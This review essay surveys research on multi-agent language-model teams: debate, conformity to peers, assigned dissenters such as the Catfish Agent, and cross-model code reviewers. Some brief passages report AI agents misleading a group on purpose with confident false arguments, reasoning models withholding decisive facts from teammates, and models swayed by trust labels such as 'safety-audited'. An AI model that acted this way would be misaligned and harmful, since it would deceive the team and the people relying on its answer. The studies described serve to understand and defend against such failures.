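An agent that searches the web or edits software chooses each step based on what it has just found, so two agents soon have different information even if they started with the same prompt. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on such tasks, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

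The study compared a single agent with several kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs. In another, the agents discussed their work. In a third, a coordinating agent assigned the work and combined the results. The table gives the single agent's success rate, followed by the relative change for each kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Separate, outputs joined | Discussion | Coordinator |
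|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another searches for regulatory news, and the coordinator combines their findings. Making an object in the video game Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. Teams often had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost at once.

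Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used more tokens. Teams with a coordinator used almost four times as many as a single agent, so extra computation may explain some of their gain in financial analysis. The joined outputs also provide little evidence about voting, because the software neither compared the answers nor chose the most common one.

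This matters for the study's best-known figures, on how errors spread. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Compared with a single agent, the estimate was 17.2 times for separate agents, 7.8 times for agents in discussion and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. They attribute the difference to the coordinator's ability to catch a mistake before it reaches the final result, whereas the mistakes of separate agents go straight into it.

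These figures are estimates from the logs, not error rates. Teams' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The estimates did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. A coordinator probably catches some mistakes, but a vote might catch many of them too.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. But discussion helped slightly with office work, where a single agent already did well, and a coordinator lowered success by 19% on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The command-line and software results come from 20 tasks each, and the nine-study audit includes them, so they do not confirm it independently.

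### Between isolation and open discussion

A team can choose something between total separation and sharing everything. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, used matched budgets to study 11 optimization tasks in which a program scores each solution. Different model families began with differently structured solutions, but the agents' proposals converged within one round once they read each other's complete solutions. Agents mostly stayed close to the first solution they saw. Criticism helped only when the agents could easily identify which rule a solution broke and fix the violation.

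Converging early is especially harmful when a program can test which solution is best, because the agents don't need to agree and one unusual attempt may help more than several similar ones.

Early convergence also matters in tasks that call for a range of ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined teams that wrote research proposals on 20 topics, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. Its main measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. As teams grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by team size gives about 3.3 distinct ideas for the larger teams, compared with 3.1 for the smaller ones.

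Some teams used a version of the nominal group technique, in which agents write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. These teams began with more varied ideas than teams in open discussion. Teams that split into subgroups kept up more substantial criticism in the second half of the discussion. Both designs delay contact but still allow it.

Rank also affected variety. Teams of agents playing junior researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for teams playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 gave those marks itself. When all agents could speak as equals, senior personas produced more varied ideas than junior ones, so the loss of variety seems to come from combining expertise with hierarchy.

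More variety does not mean more accuracy, and the study does not claim that its results apply to problems with one correct answer, such as mathematics. On such problems, a blind first answer is useful mainly as a vote. On MMLU-Pro, stopping after the first answers and voting would have used 78% fewer tokens. The estimated loss of accuracy was less than one point, which could easily be due to chance.

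Another compromise is to control which peers an agent can read. Choi and colleagues tested a simple version in which agents read only some of the others' answers. After two rounds, average accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 71.5% for full debate. Reading fewer answers saves tokens but does not by itself make the team more accurate.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train a small program that measures, after each round, how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are and then decides which answers each agent will read next. A second program adjusts how much randomness each agent uses when it writes. Both learn from whether the team's final answer was right. Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy and lower token use than existing debate methods on tests of mathematics and question answering.

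They chose similarity because agents are often confident in wrong answers, but similarity does not show which peer is right either. The program can only learn patterns, such as when an agent should listen to a majority, and those patterns may change with a different model or type of question.

### Which tasks suit separation

Keeping agents apart works best when they all have the same evidence, they make different mistakes, and software can count or score the answers. School arithmetic and optimization problems with an automatic scorer both meet these conditions. Agents can also write lists of ideas separately, and someone can then merge the lists.

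Counting votes doesn't work for reports and plans, because no two will be identical. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that researchers compare debate on such tasks with a method that involves minimal contact, in which several agents write separately and another agent then reads all their drafts. On multiple-choice questions, a related method in which models combine earlier answers was 7.2 points less accurate than voting with the same number of tokens. A final reader therefore makes most sense where votes can't be counted, and even there its mistakes can undo the work of agents that were right.

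## Does an agent told to disagree make the team more accurate?

When agents have to read each other's work, for example because each holds different facts, a designer can assign one of them to object with just another prompt. In human groups, an assigned critic tends to help, but less than someone who sincerely disagrees. With agents, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the team is wrong to begin with and whether the dissenter has anything new to contribute.

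### A dissenter for medical teams

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built the Catfish Agent, a dissenter for teams of agents that answer medical questions. It is named after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep the sardines moving. The agent is meant to break up what they call silent agreement, in which a team settles on a diagnosis without discussing, criticizing or checking it.

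A moderator agent rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. It answers basic questions alone, and the Catfish Agent comments if it finds a fault in the reasoning. For intermediate questions, the moderator recruits several specialist agents and gives the Catfish Agent a specialty. The specialists write their diagnoses separately and then discuss them in turns, while the Catfish Agent looks for contradictions, weak justifications and overlooked diagnoses. The discussion ends if the team has settled and two objections in a row produce no real disagreement. For advanced questions, several teams work one after another, and the Catfish Agent can choose its own specialty and move between teams.

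The Catfish Agent adjusts the tone of its objections to how readily the other agents agree. If they are beginning to settle on thin evidence, it gently asks them to consider more possibilities. If they have reached a conclusion without good support, it asks pointed questions about their assumptions. It challenges their reasoning outright only when they agree quickly and uncritically.

In one example, a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant may have a blood clot in her lung. The moderator chose a CT scan of the lung's arteries, the usual test. The Catfish Agent objected that the scan would expose the fetus to radiation and suggested a different kind of scan, which was the correct answer. The objection drew attention to a fact the moderator had neglected, but it added no new facts, because both agents ran on the same model and had read the same question.

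Silent agreement was much less common in teams with the Catfish Agent. On difficult medical exam questions from MedQA, these teams reached 17% of their answers this way, compared with 64% for MedAgents and 61% for MDAgents, two earlier systems. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, the figures were 11%, 89% and 61%, respectively.

Reducing silent agreement does not necessarily reduce errors, however. In MedAgents, silent agreement produced 64% of all MedQA answers and 62% of the wrong ones, so it was no more common among errors than overall. In MDAgents, it was somewhat more common among errors, at 68% compared with 61% overall. Wang and colleagues report statistically significant links between silence and error in both systems, but judging by these percentages, much of the silence seems to have been harmless.

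### How much of the gain comes from dissent?

Wang and colleagues emphasize that their team, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the best single model, DeepSeek-R1, by an average of 12.7 points on nine sets of difficult questions. Comparing the team with o3-mini alone shows the system's contribution more clearly, and that gain is larger, from 28% to 45%. Both use the same base model, so a stronger model can't explain the gain. Extra computation might, because a moderator, several specialists and a critic exchanging messages use much more of it than one call to o3-mini.

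With GPT-4o, a single answer was right 18% of the time on average over the nine sets, self-consistency voting 25%, and the Catfish team 33%. The Catfish team beat voting by eight percentage points, but Wang and colleagues did not give the two methods the same compute budget.

They also removed parts of the system and ran it again on MedQA with GPT-4o.

| Version | Accuracy | Silent agreement on intermediate questions |
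|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Catfish Agent advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Catfish Agent joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, adjusting its tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The rise in accuracy from 36% to 50% is the best evidence for the Catfish Agent, because the base model and the rest of the system stay the same. But adding the agent also adds model calls, and the other agents write more because they have to reply. None of the versions includes an extra agent that asks everyone to check their work without disagreeing, so the gain could come from the additional work rather than the dissent. The accuracy figures also seem to come from only about 100 questions. If so, the five points gained by adjusting the tone could easily be chance, and the full 14-point gain is only slightly more than chance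 would plausibly produce.

The choice of questions probably matters more. The benchmark's difficult questions were selected partly by how models had performed on them, so a model's first answer is usually wrong. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. GPT-4o alone got 9% of the difficult ones right. The Catfish team scored between 34% and 37% with each of three base models, about the same as guessing. When nearly every first answer is wrong, anything that makes agents abandon their first answer will raise accuracy, whether or not the objections are any good.

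As with discussion in general, the benefit depends on how often the team is already right. If the team is right 36% of the time, a dissenter improves accuracy even if it is only 0.6 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the team is right 80% of the time, the dissenter must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The same Catfish Agent could help on these difficult questions and do harm on ordinary ones.

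The Catfish Agent's trigger is also debatable. In *MediHive*, another system for medical questions, agents debate only when they disagree, for example when fewer than 80% of them give the same answer. This saves computation on easy questions and leaves correct agreement alone, but it cannot catch an error that all the agents share. The Catfish Agent can catch such errors, but it also disturbs teams that agree because they are right. Neither medical study compares triggered dissenters with permanent ones or with the rotating role that Janis recommended, so it is still unclear how often an agent team should have a dissenter.

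### From Asch's lines to 23 language models

In real discussions, it is hard to tell whether an objection helped because it was right or because it broke the group's unanimity. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s offer a way to find out. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes them and adapts them to language models. Asch seated one real participant among seven to nine helpers posing as participants. Everyone had to say which of three lines was as long as a target line, and the answer was obvious. On some trials, the helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn, and participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When one helper gave the right answer instead, this fell to about 5.5%.

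Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar experiment on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. It then saw the question again, along with answers that the researchers had written and attributed to up to four "other AI assistants". The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). The table shows how often a model switched from a right answer to the wrong one its peers gave.

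| Answers from the other assistants | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, each with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some models conformed far more often than others. Against four wrong peers on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat adopted their answer 1.8% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat 83.7%. A model's size did not predict how often it conformed, but models that were more accurate on MMLU and GPQA conformed less on those tests. Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept when one peer was wrong, conformity on MMLU fell to 14.7%.

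Asch's participants could see that the group was wrong, so they had to ignore what they saw to agree with it. A model with only weak recall of a date has much less to go on, and four matching answers from other agents could be good evidence. Adopting their answer is not necessarily irrational, even when it is wrong.

Models were less likely to follow peers that claimed to be absolutely certain than peers that simply stated the answer. The "brief reason" was slightly more persuasive on average, even though it was only a claim that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", without any supporting argument. The result for claimed certainty is another reason to doubt that the Catfish Agent benefits from its stronger tone.

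### Why a wrong dissenter hardly helps

On MMLU, replacing one of the four wrong peers with a peer that gave the right answer reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3%. This both removes a wrong answer and adds a right one, so the comparison alone doesn't show which of the two reduced conformity.

In the Devil's Advocate method, which Hussain and Nielbo took from a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, three peers give a model the same wrong answer and a fourth gives a different wrong answer. Despite the method's name, the version Hussain and Nielbo tested does not instruct any model to disagree. It helps separate the effect of breaking unanimity from the effect of hearing the right answer, because the peers disagree but none of them gives the correct answer.

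A dissenting peer made little difference. Resistance, the share of right answers that models keep when their peers give wrong ones, rose by 1.5 points on MMLU, which could be due to chance, and fell by 0.7 points on GPQA. It fell in about half of the individual models. Soffer and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that such a peer does reduce conformity. The results may differ because a model that switches from the majority's answer to the dissenter's is no longer conforming but is still wrong.

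A correct dissenter thus helps mainly by stating the right answer, and telling an agent to disagree doesn't ensure that it will. Even if the group is wrong, the agent still has to choose among the remaining options, and most of them may be wrong too.

### Rejecting right and wrong peers alike

Hussain and Nielbo tested five more methods, all of which change the model's instructions. Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the facts and ignore how the others framed their answers. Empowered Persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert. Reflection asks it to reconsider the question on its merits. Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo designed themselves, tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right. The last asks it to work through the problem step by step before answering.

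Each model went through every method twice. One run used peers that gave wrong answers, to measure resistance, and the other used peers that gave right answers, to measure receptivity, which is the share of its own wrong answers that the model corrected.

| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
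| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The figures are changes in percentage points compared with no method. On MMLU, reflection raised the share of right answers that models kept from 75% to about 83%, but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected from 60% to 44%. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the first five methods and the untreated models lie close to a single downward line. The line also sloped down for 22 of the 23 models individually on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two tests, so the pattern does not come from averaging different models.

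A model that answers immediately can only choose between its own answer and its peers' answers. An instruction can make it favor its own answer more, but gives it no information about which answer is right. The model can't distinguish right peers from wrong ones, so giving peers less weight leads it to reject both.

Whether this trade improves accuracy depends on how often each situation occurs. With Reflection, a model gains 7.9 points of resistance but loses 15.3 points of receptivity. It becomes more accurate only if it is right against a wrong group about twice as often as it is wrong against a right group. Suppose five agents answer yes/no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. A given agent is right while the other four are all wrong on 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.6% of questions, and wrong while they are all right on 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 7.2%. The second situation is about 13 times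 as common, so Reflection would make this agent less accurate. It could still help if an attacker controls the other agents, or if they share a misconception that this agent doesn't.

The experiment also gave Anchored Reconsideration a harder task than it would face in many debates, where peers show calculations that an agent can check. Here the peers stated only their answers, so a model that waited for a specific reason could not find one in their messages even when they were right. Hussain and Nielbo also tested only one wording of each method and a single exchange, so the exact losses could change with different prompts or a longer discussion.

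### When working it out first helps

Step-by-step reasoning was the exception on MMLU, but only in subjects where a model can usually derive the answer. Hussain and Nielbo put 20 subjects in this group, including mathematics and physics, and classed the other 37, such as history and law, as depending mainly on recall. Reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% in the first group, but changed neither significantly in the second.

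Deriving an answer gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. If its first answer was right, the derivation tends to confirm it. If not, the derivation may lead to the answer the peers already gave. This only works if the model can complete the derivation correctly. GPQA answers can often be derived, but these models answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly when working alone, and reasoning there had the same kind of drawback as the other methods. SimpleQA questions ask for facts that can't be derived, so the model can't get this evidence there.

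Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which makes it easier to find a difference that isn't real. However, a rater who knew nothing about the study then applied their written rule and sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. A more serious problem is that the models chose their first answers immediately, and no condition let them reason without peers. Some of the improvement in receptivity may therefore be correction that the models would have made on their own.

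Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool call to work better than reasoning, because the result doesn't depend on the model completing a derivation, but they did not test this. For a team that solves arithmetic problems or writes code, it would be sensible to have each agent work out its answer or run its code before reading the others' answers, instead of telling it to stand firm.

### One ally and the group it belongs to

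Soffer and colleagues looked more closely at whether one ally helps. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks ranging from comparing lines to logical deduction. Each model saw seven scripted peers' answers to questions it had answered correctly alone.

On average, the models conformed 13.3% of the time when all seven were wrong and 14.1% when one of the seven gave the right answer, a difference that could be chance. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with that one ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models' conformity fell mostly as the right answers approached or reached a majority, which suggests that these models were mainly counting answers.

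This result is less encouraging than Hussain and Nielbo's, which showed a clear benefit from a single correct dissenter. Their models had at least 14 billion parameters, and their dissenter was one voice in four instead of one in seven. Both differences would make a dissenter more effective if models respond to the number of peers on each side.

Soffer and colleagues then added a sentence that put the model in a group and labelled each peer as a member of that group or another one. Some labels were meaningless, such as Group Blue and Group Green. Others identified peers as AI or human, or by model family. The table shows conformity averaged over the three kinds of label.

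| Wrong majority | No ally | Right ally from the model's group | Right ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A right answer from an outsider made models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group. This also happened when the outsider was the only human among AI peers, with conformity at 20.0%. Claims of trustworthiness had a larger effect, with conformity reaching 35.8% when the wrong majority carried a label such as "safety-audited" and the right ally did not.

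Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. But Soffer and colleagues tested only majorities that gave wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning or an outsider's label also made models reject the majority's answer when it was right.

A prompt that introduces a team's assigned dissenter as an outside critic may make the other agents give its objections less weight. None of these experiments tested the label "devil's advocate", but leaving out identities does no harm unless agents need them to judge a claim.

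### When the dissenter misleads the group

When a team is already right, a devil's advocate has to make the best available case for a wrong answer. In one example from *Silence is Not Consensus*, a team was considering two closely related drugs for a patient with kidney disease. The Catfish Agent argued for a different blood-pressure drug, and the team leader adopted it. A second team returned to one of the original two, which was the correct answer and became the final one. The Catfish Agent had persuaded the first team to accept a wrong answer, although Wang and colleagues present the case as a success for the agent.

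In *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026), a single agent set out to mislead a debate with coherent, confident arguments. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt. Letting agents retrieve documents could make the attack more effective, because the documents made bad arguments look more credible.

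This is a worst case, since a devil's advocate doesn't have to hide its role or keep arguing until the others give in. But an agent can also mislead a group unintentionally. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates among three models that identify plant diseases from photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as a reason for changing a verdict. The count doesn't show how many of those changes were mistakes, and a model's stated reason for a change may not be the real one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any system that treats an agent's persistence as evidence of knowledge.

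A designer can limit the damage by having the dissenter list objections but not vote. If the team then abandons its saved first answer, the designer can require a check before accepting the new one.

### Does assigned dissent fail for the same reason as in people?

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people tend to argue badly for an assigned position, but models seem to have less trouble when their role is to criticize. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models had to defend or criticize political statements. A single contradicting fact often made a model drop the role of defender, but models mostly kept to the role of critic. A model told to disagree may therefore keep objecting when nothing is wrong, whereas a person might give up too soon.

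People and agents both have trouble making use of an assigned dissenter, though probably for different reasons. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people take an objection less seriously when they know it was assigned. Agents have a more basic difficulty telling good objections from bad ones. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic problems, agents seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but doing so contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Weaker models were poor at judging the quality of their peers' arguments, so they would struggle to benefit from a dissenter even if it were right.

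Researchers could easily repeat Nemeth's comparison using agents by showing them the same objection with and without a note that the objector had been told to disagree. If the note made no difference, any failure of assigned dissent in agents would be due only to what the dissenter says and how well the others judge it.

Agents, like people, also sometimes keep their disagreement to themselves. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once for the group and once in a separate query with a promise that nobody would see the answer. Sometimes an agent gave the majority's answer in public even though its previous private answer was different. Mansuri and colleagues call this withholding and caution that a private answer is not necessarily what a model believes.

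They use a mathematical model to work out when a few right agents can win over a team that is mostly wrong. Let c be the share of occasions on which an agent that disagrees withholds its answer. Let a be the chance that an agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer in private. Finally, let γ (gamma) be the net rate at which seeing disagreement moves agents from wrong answers to right ones. In each round, the number of right agents is multiplied by about

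1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The second term counts the right agents that the team loses through withholding, and the third counts those it gains from open disagreement. The right minority grows only if the gains are larger, which requires

c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so agents with the right answer can win if they withhold it less than 55% of the time. If agents adopt the majority's view more readily (a = 0.9), the limit falls to 0.4.

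Tests with nine models on problems with divided evidence mostly supported this prediction. Discussion helped more when agents had instructions to answer honestly, and less when they had instructions to value cohesion. The honesty instruction only required agents to state the answer they would have given in private. It is closer to a request for sincere dissent than to a devil's advocate role, which requires an agent to oppose others.

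Telling an agent to disagree can help only if agents are withholding their private answers. When Mansuri and colleagues made four models always state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave mostly the same answers in private and in public. Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they adopted the majority's answer in private more often. They benefited more from discussion when reasoning was switched off.

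The experiments in which reasoning made agents more independent used different tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict this result. An agent can solve a mathematics problem with the information it already has, but when each agent holds only some of the facts, careful reasoning from them can lead to the wrong answer and make the agent harder to correct.

Agents withheld least on problems where a private fact ruled out an option, and more where a fact only slightly weakened the majority's case. Reasoning models tended to share the facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that would have led the team to the right one. GPT-4o-mini was worse at using the facts it received, but it shared more of the decisive facts, and its teams gained more from discussion.

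## Do separate reviewer agents catch what the team missed?

A reviewer agent, unlike a dissenter, stays out of the team's discussion. It checks the finished work and reports faults, much as a red team attacks a plan its members did not write. Whether it helps depends on how many faults it finds and how often it objects to correct work.

### Choices in the design

GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, includes a reviewer called Rubber Duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent gives its plan, code or tests to a second agent that runs on a different model. The reviewer can read the project's files but cannot edit them. It sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and is instructed to ignore style. The main agent then decides how to respond.

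The reviewer runs on a different model so that it can catch mistakes that another copy of the main agent's model would repeat. Read-only access keeps the reviewer from replacing sound work with its own. The main agent makes the final decision, so it can reject bad objections, but it may also reject good ones because it produced the work. A human or a third agent could decide instead, but would know less about the task.

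A developer can also choose what the reviewer sees. If the reviewer never reads the team's discussion, it can't pick up a misreading that sounded convincing there. Some designs also hide the original request so that the reviewer judges only the work itself, but then it can miss errors that depend on what was asked. In the treasure-chest problem, 175 + 35 + 70 = 280 is correct arithmetic, and a reviewer who hasn't read the question can't see that 35 is the wrong number of rubies.

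### Why the catch rate misleads

Suppose a team produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 of the wrong ones and also objects to 135 of the 900 right ones. If half of those false objections lead to a harmful change, the team adds about 67 new errors. Even if it correctly repairs all 60 errors the reviewer caught, it ends up with more errors than it started with.

As with a round of discussion, whether this reviewer helps depends on how often the team is already right. It gets at most 60% of wrong outputs fixed and spoils 7.5% of right ones, so it can help only a team that is right less than about 89% of the time. A developer therefore can't decide whether to use the reviewer from its catch rate on faulty work alone.

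False objections are a problem with language models. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models precise task descriptions and correct programs, and the models frequently concluded that the programs did not meet the requirements. More elaborate prompts can make this worse because they encourage a model to find something to criticize.

### Claude and GPT as each other's reviewers

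Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured how often review fixed a faulty program and, separately, how often it broke a working one. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems of medium or high difficulty, then had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then wrote the final program without running any code. It could return the draft unchanged. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each program worked.

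| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

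Review clearly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, even when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. Claude's drafts needed little repair, and when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, it broke 13 working programs and fixed three. That net loss is only just statistically significant.

Claude was the better reviewer for both writers. If the main benefit came from using a different model, GPT-5.5 should have reviewed Claude's drafts better than Claude did, but it did worse. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, in which code repair helped most when a stronger model worked on a weaker model's draft.

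Claude may also have been solving the problems again instead of looking for faults. Alone, it passed slightly more tasks than the pair in which it reviewed GPT-5.5, at about half the cost ($0.23 per task against $0.44). A developer with access to both models would have done better to let Claude write the program and skip the review. Some repairs had nothing to do with reasoning. In one case the reviewer just removed formatting marks that had kept the testing software from reading the draft.

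In this experiment, the reviewer's program automatically became the final one, so nobody could reject a review. In one case, GPT-5.5 discarded a working method that used a sorted list and wrote a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is uncertain, while Claude repairs one detail and leaves the rest alone. But they did not count rewrites, and their table of cases lists the careful repair they credit to Claude as GPT-5.5's work. Either way, it is sensible to have the reviewer first decide whether the draft needs any change and keep its structure when in doubt, as they propose.

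### What a second model finds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the pieces, and a program matched their findings with the list of planted errors. The table gives averages per review.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
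|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The conversation that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work only | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Every reviewer missed most of the planted errors, and about two-thirds or more of what each reported did not match any of them. Some of those findings may have been real faults that Claude had made by accident, so the last column may overstate false objections. Every piece contained planted errors, so the experiment can't show how often these models object to faultless work.

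GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but on a score that combines both columns it was not significantly better than Claude in a new session. Hiding the conversation made no significant difference. When Claude reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation, it did significantly worse than in a new session. Hiding the original request from the other reviewers raised the combined score by two or three points for the Gemini models but not for GPT-5.4, and Song did not test whether those gains were statistically significant.

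The clearest argument for a second model comes from pairs of reviews. In the first run, a Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had only 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7%. But GPT-5.4 alone found more errors than Claude alone, and the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews (82 of 145 errors against 76, excluding one piece on which a review failed). As in the coding experiment, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one.

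The measurements have problems too. Twenty of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, but the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of what Claude found. Song also could not check the Claude reviews against the model's original output. The pairing that gave 56.7% was a favorable one, since no possible combination of runs scored higher and the lowest scored 44.7%. Pairs of Claude reviews still scored lower than that, from 30.0% to 42.7%.

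The better reviewer depended on the kind of work. When the reviewers saw only the work itself, Claude had the higher combined score on code (40.7% against 29.8% for GPT-5.4), and GPT-5.4 had the higher one on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). These differences come from ten pieces of each kind, and Song did not test them statistically, so they are better grounds for trying both reviewers on one's own work than for choosing between them.

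A smaller test on 12 news articles had similar results for factual errors. Three Claude reviews together found 55.8% of the errors, three GPT-5.4 reviews found 76.7%, and all six found 86.0%. Six reviews would be expected to find more errors than three, so this is weak evidence about the value of mixing models.

Cross-model review also produces its own kind of false objection. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the 1,995 unmatched findings from the other companies' models claimed that a tool or feature did not exist. It may have been missing only from the reviewer's training data, which differed from the author's. If the author accepts a false objection of this kind, it will remove something correct.

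### Deciding which objections to accept

Reviewers' severity labels do little to separate correct findings from doubtful ones. In Song's experiment, the other companies' models rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, and 54.7% of their unmatched ones. A team that acted only on findings with those ratings would miss almost a third of the correct ones and still have to deal with more than half of the unmatched ones.

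Running the code is a better way to decide whether an objection is right. If the reviewer claims that a program fails on an empty list, someone can run it on one. A false objection then wastes a little computation but doesn't damage the work. The result is also new evidence, which a similar model can't provide by rereading the same text.

Xiang and colleagues expect reviewers with tools to do better than theirs, which could only read, but their experiment doesn't show how much better. Rubber Duck's reviewer can't run commands that change the project, but the main agent can write and run tests before it acts on an objection.

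Tests can contain the same mistake as the code, though. An agent that has misread the treasure-chest problem will write a test that expects 280, and its wrong program will pass. This is presumably why GitHub tells the main agent to consult the reviewer after writing tests but before running them. A reviewer that sees the original request and writes its own tests from it gives better protection.

The equivalent of a test for a research report is checking the cited source for the claim. This can settle whether a quotation or figure is right, but it helps much less with an objection that the report has overlooked something important, which someone still has to judge.

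### Agents that review their own team

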